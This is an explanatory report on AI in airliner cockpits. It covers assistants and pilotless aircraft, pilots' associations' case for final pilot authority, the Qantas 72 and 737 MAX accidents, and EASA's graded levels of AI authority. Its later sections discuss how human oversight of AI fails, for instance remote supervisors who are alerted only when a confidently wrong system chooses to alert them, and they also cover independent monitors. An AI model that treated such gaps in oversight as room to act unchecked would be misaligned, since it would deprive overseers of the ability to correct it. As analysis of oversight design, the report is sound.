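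FOR-DEC AI only advises the crew. It is named after a routine that many crews already learn for making decisions under pressure: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Its developer, the Spanish company Kairos Aeroespacial, designed the software to help with the first three steps by organising information, comparing options and pointing out what is uncertain. "The pilot remains the decision-maker", the company says, and it intends the crew to be able to trace the reasoning behind any suggestion. The software can still shape a decision without formal authority, because a hurried crew may never consider the best airport if it is missing from the software's list.

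The system was one of ten finalists, chosen from 50 entries, in a contest at EASA's AI Days conference in Cologne on 9 and 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that attendees voted for the winners. Reaching the final therefore shows that the idea interested the regulator but does not amount to approval. In a brochure that also invites investors, Kairos Aeroespacial claims to have validated the software in an A350 full-flight simulator and to have followed EASA's guidance.

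Research institutes have begun to test similar assistants. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied AIR-DA, which helps crews follow controllers' instructions and clearances. DLR (2025) set out to measure how the assistant affects pilots' workload, decisions and situation awareness (how well they know what is going on around them), and how much they need to know about the AI before they trust it. These are better questions than whether a demonstration succeeded, because an assistant can work as designed and still distract the crew. The study was not wholly independent, since CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes it as part of JARVIS, the EU-funded project that is developing the assistant.

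DARWIN, a project developing a "digital co-pilot", makes the largest claim for a cockpit assistant. According to DLR's *DARWIN*, flight trials confirmed that the assistant reduces workload and can safely support airliners with one pilot at the controls in cruise, or with only one pilot aboard. A few trial flights can measure workload, but they are unlikely to include the rare events on which safety with one pilot largely depends, such as the pilot collapsing during another failure.

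### Flying with no pilot aboard

A person can still be in control of an aircraft that has no pilot aboard. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, first landed a Caravan automatically in June 2020, according to Fortune (2020). In November 2023 it flew one with nobody aboard while a remote pilot supervised from the ground. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in 2023, which settled what Reliable Robotics would have to prove but did not approve the system.

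A remote pilot cannot look out of the aircraft's window to see other aircraft. During a remotely piloted flight of the company's Caravan, NASA used a ground-based system from Collins Aerospace to detect nearby traffic and relay it to the pilot. An initial analysis found that the radar was actively surveying the airspace. This finding comes from outside the company, but it covers only the radar, not how well the aircraft flies itself.

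Joby, another American company, flew an automated Caravan between Hawaiian islands every day during a US military exercise, with its operators thousands of miles away at a ground station in Guam. The aircraft can taxi, take off, land and accept a new flight plan on the way, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*. A safety pilot was still aboard every flight.

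EHang, a Chinese manufacturer, has gone further with regulators. In October 2023 China's civil aviation authority certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, a small electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. In March 2025 the authority issued the first certificates for companies to operate it commercially. Staff on the ground monitor the flights. EHang's success owes much to the simplicity of the job. The aircraft performs all of a pilot's tasks, but on short, low flights that require little judgement because people have planned the routes in advance. Its success is therefore limited evidence of whether an automated airliner could find its way around storms to a crowded airport.

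Wisk, which Boeing owns, is designing a four-seat air taxi on a similar principle, with no pilot aboard and a supervisor on the ground. The aircraft is still in development, and Wisk is seeking FAA certification for it.

| Project | Testing or service | Who can intervene | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTOL | Six flights with 30 take-offs and landings | Two pilots aboard | Demonstrator only |
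| DragonFly | Test flights and taxi trials; Airbus gave no total | Pilots aboard | Demonstrator only |
| Optimate | 500 hours on the tarmac | Crew, who decide on any diversion | Demonstrator only |
| Merlin | 25 flights in Alaska; "hundreds" in all, by the company's count | Test or safety pilot aboard | In progress in New Zealand and the US |
| FOR-DEC AI | Simulator, by the company's account | Crew make every decision | Contest finalist, with no approval implied |
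| Reliable Robotics | Test flights, including one with nobody aboard | Remote pilot | FAA accepted the plan in 2023 |
| EHang EH216-S | Cleared for commercial flights in 2025 | Staff on the ground | Certified in China in 2023 |
| Wisk | In development | Supervisor on the ground | Seeking FAA certification |

### Past forecasts and what became of them

Developers have predicted demonstrations fairly well. In January 2020, Airbus expected the ATTOL aircraft to taxi and land using cameras by mid-2020, and in June it announced that the aircraft had done both. Optimate ran a little late. Airbus' *Meet Optimate, an extra pair of eyes and ears for pilots* (2024) scheduled automated taxiing on an A350 for the last quarter of 2024, but FlightGlobal dates the aircraft's ground tests in real traffic to March 2025.

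Predictions about commercial service have been less accurate. *Deep Learning Is in the Air*, an article about Xwing, reported that the company was aiming for crewless commercial cargo flights in 2022. In late 2024, AIN still listed Xwing among the companies flying experimental aircraft.

In 2017, Airbus expected the technology for reduced crews to be ready by 2025. In 2025, airliners still had two pilots, and EASA reportedly did not foresee single-pilot airliners within a decade.

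The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Airbus was predicting when the technology would be ready and EASA was considering when airlines might use it. Airbus could argue that its equipment was ready and the rules were late, but the record gives that argument limited support. In 2025 tests in the Optimate project were still showing that GPS was not reliable enough to position an aircraft on the ground, although an airline that wanted only one pilot at the controls during cruise would not need automatic taxiing. The equipment's main job would be to cope when the only pilot cannot, and a working prototype does not make it ready until someone has shown that it can do so.

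These few cases are not a proper sample, and companies that quietly missed their dates are easy to overlook. Still, the gap between demonstration and service is expected, because a demonstration has to succeed in conditions the developer picks, while a certified system must be acceptably safe in all the conditions it is likely to meet.

Regulators' timetables are a better guide to when approval might become possible. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) dates the agency's first guidance on machine learning that assists people to December 2021. Draft guidance that also covered AI working in a team with people followed in February 2023. The Roadmap still listed how to prepare for the certification and approval of advanced automation as an open question. EASA did not extend its guidance to advanced automation until June 2026, according to Ryan.

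EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, almost four years after its first guidance, and they cover only assistance and teaming. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation. If EASA took as long to move from guidance to a proposed rule for advanced automation, that proposal would arrive around 2030. This estimate extrapolates from a single case, and the later stage could go faster because EASA has already done the groundwork, or slower because the questions are harder. EASA can also certify individual projects before general rules exist by writing special conditions for them, and the Roadmap says EASA has begun to do so.

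### Complex tasks and the need for AI

Some of the clearest forecasts concern air traffic controllers. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, expects that controllers' simple tasks can be highly automated without AI, while more complex ones will require it. This forecast, from SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, does not cover cockpits, but it fits the pattern in aircraft, where engineers turned to machine learning when they wanted software to interpret images or speech.

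SESAR JU expects European traffic management to be at level 0, the bottom of its automation scale, in 2030, with AI gradually coming into use in support roles. By 2035 it expects level 2, at which automation proposes the best solution and a controller improves it where necessary and has the final say. By 2045 it expects certain phases of flight to reach level 4, at which automation runs the traffic under human supervision and hands some of the work back to a person when a situation becomes too complex. People would therefore be needed most in the hardest cases, after years of handling fewer easy ones.

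"AI" here can include software that reasons from explicit rules and stored knowledge, as well as machine learning. EASA's Roadmap notes that aviation's safety standards have pushed some applicants towards this rule-based software, which is easier to inspect. It may be better suited to choosing a diversion airport than to interpreting a camera image, because engineers can list the considerations for choosing an airport but struggle to do so for interpreting an image.

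General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, is progressing much faster than any of these timetables. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. That is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, and a reason not to assume that cockpit software will improve only at its past rate. It is little help in judging whether software is safe to fly. If software misreads a runway on final approach, the crew cannot discard the attempt and run it again, as a programmer can. Flying also demands far higher reliability than success half the time. Even software that handled 999 out of 1,000 landings correctly would fail about once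 a day at an airline that makes 1,000 landings a day.

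## The case that harder tasks make pilot authority more necessary

Pilots' associations argue that a pilot's final authority matters more as automation takes on harder tasks. The most detailed statements come from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the American union ALPA. All three accept a good deal of automation. In their December 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, ECA and IFALPA agree that AI may help crews make decisions and handle large amounts of data, but they object to letting it make the decisions itself.

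### What the associations want

ECA and IFALPA want an AI system in the cockpit to offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. The pilot would choose an option, or none, and start any action that follows. They also say the pilot must be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output. IFALPA says pilots must be able to instantly override or disengage any automated system that influences an aircraft's path, speed or energy.

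Some of the systems on trial already come close to following these rules. FOR-DEC AI, for example, only compares options for the crew. DragonFly breaks the rules because it can carry out a diversion by itself. Merlin's software is harder to judge. The pilot authorises each turn, but a controller's instruction normally has one correct reading, so the software has no options to offer.

The rules are not entirely consistent. ECA and IFALPA say AI should have the same authority as "any normal aircraft system", but on an Airbus, envelope protection is a normal aircraft system, and it can block a pilot's command.

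The associations also insist on at least two pilots on the flight deck at all times, which Francis (2025) calls the "essential safeguard" in *RCO Update*, an article for ALPA. This demand is separate from the demand for full authority over the automation, which a pilot flying alone could have and two pilots could lack.

### The argument in four premises

None of the associations sets out its argument for pilot authority in quite this form, but the steps appear in their papers and in the research they draw on:

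1. Nobody can write a complete specification of a task that requires judgement.
2. Designers therefore cannot foresee all the ways in which automation will fail at such a task.
3. Pilots can handle situations that nobody foresaw.
4. Pilots answer for the safety of the flight, and people who answer for an outcome must have matching authority over it.

If all four are true, replacing a simple function with one that requires judgement makes the pilot's authority more valuable, because the automation will meet more situations that its designers missed.

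There is good evidence that written instructions do not fully describe even fairly orderly parts of a flight. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. The published arrival procedures for major airports give a route and heights for the descent, but only 12.4 per cent of flights stayed within a mile of the route and 300 feet of the heights throughout. The analysis did not establish why. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, and controllers may have given others a shorter route. In either case, people were adapting the plan to conditions it did not cover.

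ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) warns that software which keeps learning in service may behave differently from the version that engineers tested on the ground. This argument is narrower than it looks, because developers can avoid the problem by freezing the software before certification. ECA and IFALPA raise a harder problem. Developers build and test an AI system for a declared set of conditions, called its operational design domain. Outside those conditions, the system may stop responding or, worse, make up an answer without any sign that something is wrong.

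Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), who do not represent pilots, reach a similar conclusion in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, an FAA-sponsored University of Michigan study. They expect that, even with advanced technology, aircraft will still need pilots to handle hidden hardware and software faults, unanticipated failures and floods of alarms. Part of their evidence comes from 14 accidents and incidents, including an airliner that lost its hydraulic controls and another that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. Because they chose cases in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome, the cases show that pilots can rescue an aircraft from a situation outside the checklists, but not how often they succeed.

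The premise about specifications also applies to pilots, since nobody can fully specify how an experienced captain judges a storm. ECA and IFALPA praise pilots' intuition in the same paper that rejects "black box" software because nobody can trace its decisions. This double standard can reasonably be defended, because regulators have decades of experience of how pilots fail and use training, checklists and a second pilot to guard against those failures. They have little comparable experience with software that interprets scenes or speech. The defence would weaken as the software built up a record.

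### How often pilots put things right

Investigators implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and some companies have concluded that removing pilots would make flying safer. Uber argued in 2016 that the safest air taxi network would come from reaching full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues think this reasoning rests on a biased sample, because accident reports record when pilots fail, while almost nobody records the flights that pilots keep safe. They compare it to a Second World War problem in which analysts plotted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and proposed to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where there were no holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back.

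To find out what pilots do on such flights, the NASA team interviewed 21 pilots from a major US airline during breaks between flights. The interviewers asked each pilot to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine work. They then analyzed the transcripts line by line and sorted the pilots' actions into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Pilots described working out in advance that a published arrival would not work, preparing another plan and deciding what would trigger it. They also described putting off a decision because acting without more information could make matters worse. Some reported a bird strike over the shared radio frequency, which warned the aircraft behind them but did not help their own.

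The team also looked for such behaviour in flight recorder data and found, for instance, crews who avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet by resetting their speed or slowing their descent early. The recordings confirm that pilots make these adjustments, but the interviewers did not ask how often, and 21 volunteers could not have given a reliable rate.

The rate that the associations quote comes from a 2013 report on how crews use automation by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint body of regulators, industry and researchers. Holbrook and colleagues cite the report for the figure that 20 per cent of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. The figure is based on audits in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights.

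Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, set this figure beside the 80 per cent for human error and ten years of jet flights. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) gives a result for what appears to be the same calculation. Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident, so

interventions per human-error accident = (629,000 × 0.20) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

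ALPA calls this a "thought exercise", which is about right. *A Gamble with Safety* estimates that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions do not lead to an accident when pilots intervene, which looks like the same ratio expressed as a success rate.

That percentage doesn't measure how good pilots are at preventing accidents. Many malfunctions are minor, and ALPA says they rarely result in more than a maintenance report. Nobody knows how many would have become accidents if the crew had done nothing, or how many a computer could have handled. The calculation also counts accidents caused by human error as failed interventions, even though a crew can crash an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it.

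The 20 per cent figure is more useful without the rest of the calculation. At an airline that makes 1,000 flights a day, pilots would have to deal with a malfunction on about 200 of them. A developer who wants to do without the pilot has to find another way to do that work, including the dull parts.

The case for giving pilots final authority depends on who is usually right when a pilot and the automation disagree, which the figure does not show. ALPA notes that no safety reporting system records how often pilots intervene to correct automation, because pilots consider it routine. Without such records, accident investigations are some of the best evidence.

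### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the three units that supply the flight computers with air and motion data began to send brief false values. Some wrongly indicated a very high angle of attack, as if the aircraft were close to a stall, so envelope protection pushed the nose down.

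The designers had anticipated false readings. When a value jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds. This worked unless another false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, in which case the computers could accept it. Investigators knew of no other time this flaw had pitched an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours.

The captain pulled back on his stick at once. He reported that this seemed to have no effect at first, but then the aircraft responded, having lost 650 feet. Within three minutes it pitched down again, less severely. The two events injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The crew, still facing repeated warnings, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

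The accident is a clear example of software wrongly overriding a fit pilot, but it is a weaker argument for a pilot override than it first seems, because the harm happened so quickly. Each pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and the first threw most unbelted people against the ceiling. Even if the captain had been able to overpower the software, he could hardly have reacted in time to protect them. He and his colleagues contributed more in the next 50 minutes, when they had to decide which warnings to believe, where to land and how to fly an aircraft that might pitch down again. Sarter and colleagues include the flight among those that crews rescued.

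Airbus redesigned the calculation that had accepted the false values, without giving pilots authority to override the hard limits. This was a defensible choice because the failure was rare and hard limits also help pilots who would otherwise stall.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. In simplified form, MCAS followed one rule:

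if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is above a limit, push the nose down

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. A pilot could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

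On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's final report (2019) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly brought the nose back up before he handed control to the first officer, who did not counter MCAS enough. On an earlier 737, pulling back on the control column would have interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but it did not interrupt MCAS. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

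The pilots had the means to stop it. Two switches between the seats cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault, used those switches and reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

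*Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, an August 2025 concept paper from the European Cockpit Association, cites the crashes as a warning about automation that "sidelines pilot judgment" and deprives pilots of adequate information. The point about information is stronger. Boeing's stated policy was that pilots should have final authority, and the 737 MAX formally complied because the crew could switch the motor off. But that authority was of little use to pilots who did not know what was causing the problem. Indonesia's investigators also found that the designers had made wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction.

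The crashes were not caused by the complexity of the task. MCAS compared a measured number with a limit, much as the autopilot does, which required no interpretation. A second sensor would have exposed the false reading. Neither crash therefore directly supports the claim that harder tasks make pilot authority more necessary, nor does Qantas 72.

The associations can still argue indirectly from these accidents. Capable engineers overlooked fatal behaviour in a rule that fits on one line, so they will probably overlook more in software whose rules nobody can write down. This seems right, but it supports better testing and independent backups as well as pilot authority. Boeing's repair of MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, used more than one of these remedies. The new version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also limits the stabiliser's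 movement to what a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### Responsibility and control

The argument from accountability holds even if pilots are no better than software. ECA and IFALPA hold that as long as pilots remain accountable for decisions made with AI, they must keep "a commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority". The Lion Air crash shows why understanding matters. The captain was responsible for the flight and had a switch that could have saved it, but he did not know that he needed to use it.

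The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA also worry about how shared decisions would affect pilots' behaviour. Suppose software recommends diverting to one airport and the captain prefers another. If the landing goes badly, a captain who followed the software shares the blame with it, but lawyers will question a captain who overruled it. A captain might then accept the worse airport to avoid blame. ECA says that pilots are already sometimes blamed for failures elsewhere in the system, and that fear of legal consequences may stop them from acting when a situation is unclear. Software with no formal authority could therefore still reduce the pilot's authority in practice.

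The principle requires that responsibility and authority go together, but not that both stay with the pilot. A legislature could make the manufacturer or the airline responsible for its software's decisions. The mismatch that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it, would disappear if the pilot lost responsibility along with authority. The associations therefore need a further reason for leaving both with the pilot.

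The European Cockpit Association describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport. Airlines have commercial reasons to avoid delays and diversions, and the captain can refuse to let these outweigh safety. Software that chose a diversion airport would also have to weigh cost against risk, and somebody at the manufacturer or the airline would set the weights long before the flight. A regulator could inspect those weights, perhaps more easily than it can inspect the pressure an airline puts on its captains, but nobody in the cockpit would be able to object to the software's choice during the flight.

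### Attitudes to AI and oversight

Many people in aviation share some of the associations' caution. In 2025 EASA published a survey of aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI. Airport Industry-News reports an average acceptance of 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds of respondents had reservations, and some feared that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks.

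This is weak support for pilot authority. The scenarios in EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* include software that allocates airlines to airport terminals, so the average does not measure opinion about cockpits. Most respondents also wanted oversight, but they meant regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities.

An experiment outside aviation tested whether people want more oversight when a task is harder. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. They randomly assigned each firm a description of office work suitable for a new employee. The work either was standardised, such as maintaining data, or required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results.

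The average was 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. The effect is small partly because even the simple tasks scored near the top of the scale. Complexity had a larger effect on managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone, lowering it by 0.54 points. These are stated preferences about imaginary office work. The experiment did not test whether the reviewers would have caught mistakes, so it cannot show that oversight works for either kind of task.

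### Jobs and competence

Critics can point out that pilots' unions have jobs to protect. The Points Guy's *Single pilot flights unpopular and for now unlikely* observes that technology letting airlines halve the number of pilots on each flight is against ALPA's interests. The position papers also contain economic demands. ECA and IFALPA, for instance, want pilots to receive collective compensation when developers profit from AI systems that use data from their flights.

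The associations reply that the other side has money at stake too. ALPA calls a single-pilot crew an "extremely lucrative financial incentive" for airlines. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for the UN's aviation agency by the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), says that plans for smaller crews solve no safety problem and have economic motives. It also says the plans would raise airlines' costs. If both claims are true, airlines have misjudged their own interests. That is possible, but the paper doesn't give enough evidence to show it.

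This exchange is more relevant to how many pilots are on board than to whether they have final authority. A union that cared only about jobs could accept software with the final say as long as two pilots stayed on board. On crew numbers, the associations can also cite EASA-commissioned research that could not show that having one pilot at the controls in cruise was as safe as having two.

The objection that pilots may use their authority badly is more serious, because it challenges the premise that they can handle the unforeseen. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, whose report the associations use to show how often pilots intervene, also found weaknesses in pilots' manual flying and knowledge of aircraft systems. Some pilots relied too much on automation and were reluctant to take over. The group was particularly concerned about failures that no checklist fully covers, which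 are the cases in which the associations most want a pilot in charge. Investigators also disagreed about the crew's role in the Ethiopian 302 crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but said that Ethiopia's investigators had given too little weight to how the crew handled the aircraft's speed and trim.

The associations do not deny these weaknesses, and the European Cockpit Association names the loss of flying skills as a danger of automation. They propose making pilots more competent by focusing training on judgement in complex scenarios and by giving pilots systems they can understand. IFALPA and its partners argue that more automation calls for more training, even with two pilots on board.

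That is a fair reply for an autopilot or for MCAS, which an instructor could explain in an afternoon. It is less convincing for software that finds a runway in a camera image, since even its developers may be unable to explain a particular mistake. ECA and IFALPA want to keep such software out of the cockpit until its workings can be examined. They therefore want to limit which tasks automation may take on, as well as settle who has final authority. That limit would make flying less safe if the excluded software would have made fewer mistakes than the pilots.

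## The case for transferring authority in steps

Regulators would transfer authority to automation in steps, requiring more evidence at each one, rather than leave every decision to the pilot or give some decisions to software outright. EASA has worked out this approach in the most detail. In its concept papers, it tells developers what it expects to require of AI, ahead of any binding rules. The second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them.

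The main reason to move in steps is that nobody has much experience with machine learning in certified aircraft. A regulator can let software advise crews for some years, learn how it goes wrong while pilots still make the decisions, and then consider letting it decide more. This order also suits manufacturers, most of which planned to start with assistance and work towards autonomy. EASA based its levels on industry's forecasts of what it would build, so the levels partly describe those plans, and their existence is not evidence that this order is the safest.

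EASA also limits how much can depend on the software. Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where an error would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. EASA says it will at first accept no machine learning at level A or B, however much authority the pilot keeps, and will revisit this limit as experience grows. A camera system that landed airliners in thick fog would probably fall under the ban, because the pilots could not see well enough to catch a mistake.

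### EASA's levels

The scale builds on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished and adds the question of who has authority. The 2024 concept paper started the scale at Level 1A. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also includes a Level 0 for AI that works in the background.

| Level | What the AI does | Mode of operation | User's authority |
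|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing with the user or feeding into a decision | None specified | Unaffected |
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Support | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Support | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Directed | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts on them | Supervised | Partial |
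| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Non-supervised | None |

In directed operation, a pilot can check every decision the system makes and intervene in every action. In supervised operation, the pilot can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with some independence, so the pilot and the system need a common picture of what is happening. In safeguarded operation, a person oversees the system and can override selected decisions after an alert, when safety or security requires it. In non-supervised operation, no one is there to override the system's decisions.

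Levels 2A and 2B also differ in how the pilot and software divide the work. The designers fix the division in advance at 2A, but it can change during the flight at 2B. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The pilot leaves the throttles alone but, under the definition of Level 2, must still be able to override the system at any time. However, a pilot who has agreed to leave a task to the software is likely to watch it less closely.

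A system is classified at the highest level it can reach, and that level does not change in flight, even if the crew uses only the simpler functions. A developer unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. EASA designed the levels to control transfers of authority, but in the 2024 paper they apply only to systems that contain machine learning, so they exclude some of the largest transfers so far. Airbus's hard limits, for example, have no level, although they can block a command from a healthy pilot, which Level 2B software may not do.

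### Landing or going around

Suppose an airliner is approaching a runway in mist, with a camera system that can recognise the runway. At a decision height of 200 feet, the pilot or the system has to decide whether to land or go around. EASA uses this choice only to mark the boundary between Levels 1B and 2A, but its definitions can be applied to the whole scale:

- At Level 0, software grades the camera images and stores the results for engineers. The pilots never deal with it.
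- At Level 1A, the system outlines the runway on a display. The pilots look at the outline and out of the window, and decide.
- At Level 1B, the system recommends landing or going around. A pilot accepts or rejects the advice and flies accordingly.
- At Level 2A, the system decides to continue and lands the aircraft. A pilot monitors it throughout and can go around despite its decision.
- At Level 2B, the system handles the approach while the pilot deals with a hydraulic fault. If it loses sight of the runway, it tells the pilot and starts to go around. The pilot can overrule it or take back the flying.
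- At Level 3A, the system decides. A person, perhaps on the ground, can order a go-around, but gets involved only if an alert sounds.
- At Level 3B, the system decides and nobody can intervene.

The safeguard at Level 3A looks weak for this decision. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second down a 3-degree slope descends at about 3.7 metres per second (70 × sin 3°), so from 200 feet (61 metres) it reaches the ground in about 17 seconds. In that time the person would have to notice the alert, understand the situation and send a command early enough for the aircraft to climb away. The same arrangement might work well for a diversion in cruise, where the person could have several minutes.

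The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than the example suggests. EASA describes a tool that picks radio frequencies out of controllers' speech and suggests them to the pilot. It classes this tool as Level 1B even if the software tunes the radio once the pilot has accepted the frequency. But an assistant that sets up the aircraft for an approach the pilot has chosen is classed as Level 2A. In both cases the software acts on the pilot's decision. The difference appears to be how much it does after the pilot agrees.

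### Auto-taxi and Proxima

Boeing is researching an automatic taxi system with EASA. The software listens for the aircraft's call sign, interprets the controller's taxi clearance, reads it back and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route and switches the system on, it steers, brakes and sets the thrust. It detects obstacles with lidar and stops for them, follows them or goes around them. The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system and can take over at any time.

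The concept paper classifies auto-taxi as Level 2A, although the system reads the clearance back to the controller without asking the pilots first. This leaves the pilots with only partial authority over that step, which resembles Level 2B. The paper justifies the classification by saying that a system should get the level it matches most closely. But EASA's general rule, in the same document, is that a system gets the highest level it meets, which would make auto-taxi Level 2B.

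The readback is a small part of the system, but controllers rely on it to catch misunderstandings, and a pilot can correct a wrong one only after the controller has heard it. The classification also affects how much the developer has to prove. At 2B, for instance, EASA puts much more weight on how the software communicates with the pilot. If developers can argue for a lower level because their system resembles that level overall, the steps will restrain them less than they appear to in the table.

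In 2024 EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee devised a hypothetical example of Level 2B called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large airliners with one human pilot. Proxima would enter routes, talk to controllers, lower the landing gear and manage failures. It would also monitor the pilot through cameras and sensors for signs of overload or incapacitation, using measures such as blink rate and grip strength.

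In EASA's scenario, an airliner flying from Paris to Frankfurt loses its autopilot during the descent. The pilot decides to fly the approach by hand, which takes constant attention, and Proxima takes on other work when it detects a need. EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B because it can make decisions and change the division of work, while the pilot can override it.

That classification depends on the pilot staying conscious. If the pilot collapsed, nobody aboard could supervise Proxima, so it would have to operate at Level 3 to land the aircraft. Since a system's level reflects its highest capability, a virtual co-pilot able to finish the flight alone would belong at Level 3 from the start. A virtual co-pilot without that ability would fail when the airline most needed a second pilot. Level 2B is therefore a better fit for a system that assists a healthy pilot than for one that replaces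 the second pilot.

Several systems already on trial fit lower on the scale. FOR-DEC AI and the diversion function of Optimate would be Level 1B, because the crew makes the decision. Merlin's software would be about 2A, because it turns the aircraft only after the pilot authorises the turn. If it answers controllers unprompted, though, it raises the same problem as auto-taxi. ECA and IFALPA would accept Level 1 software and could accept Level 2A systems that act only once the pilot has chosen, but their rules exclude everything from 2B upwards.

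### Difficulty is a separate matter

EASA's levels rank systems by their authority and leave out how complex the task is. In the landing example, the hard part is recognising the runway in mist, and the software has to do this at every level from 1A to 3B. Systems at the same level can also do very different work. A Level 2A system could adjust the cabin temperature or taxi an airliner across a busy airport.

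The complexity of a task affects the evidence a developer needs, but does not by itself put a system on a higher level. The developer has to show that the training and test data represent the conditions in the system's operational design domain, which takes far more effort for runways in snow than for readings from a temperature sensor.

A system at a low level can still be risky. If a Level 1A display outlines a taxiway instead of the runway, the pilots may land in the wrong place even though they keep full authority. Even for the radio-frequency tool, EASA identifies a risk that pilots will become complacent and rely on it too much.

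A high level on EASA's scale does not always require advanced technology. EHang's pilotless aircraft makes simple flights, yet it would probably be at Level 3 if the scale applied to it. Merlin's software works with a pilot in charge, but its task of interpreting a controller's speech is arguably harder.

Experience with a simple task at one level of authority does not justify giving software the same authority over a harder task, which is a problem for the step-by-step argument. Regulators would learn more from each step if they increased either authority or task complexity and held the other constant, because they could then tell which had caused any new failures.

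### Level 3 and Issue 03

EASA published its proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the third issue opens the way to operations in which the user is "either remotely present, or not present". It also covers more kinds of AI, including software that learns by trial and error and software that reasons from stored knowledge.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the 239-page proposal, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person.

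Remote oversight depends on the system alerting its supervisor. A system that mistakes a taxiway for the runway with high confidence will not raise an alert, so the remote supervisor would not learn of the mistake. A separate device that checks the system's work could catch some of these mistakes, which is roughly the idea behind delegated oversight.

The essay also describes a proposed credit for a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when equipment fails, without crediting the accidents that the equipment prevents. Under the proposal, if a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be reduced by one. An EASA board would judge each case. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure, and no system's assurance level could drop below a fixed minimum.

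An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens 20 times in every 100 million flights. A new system would prevent half of these accidents but cause two of its own, so

net benefit = accidents prevented − accidents caused = 10 − 2 = 8 per 100 million flights

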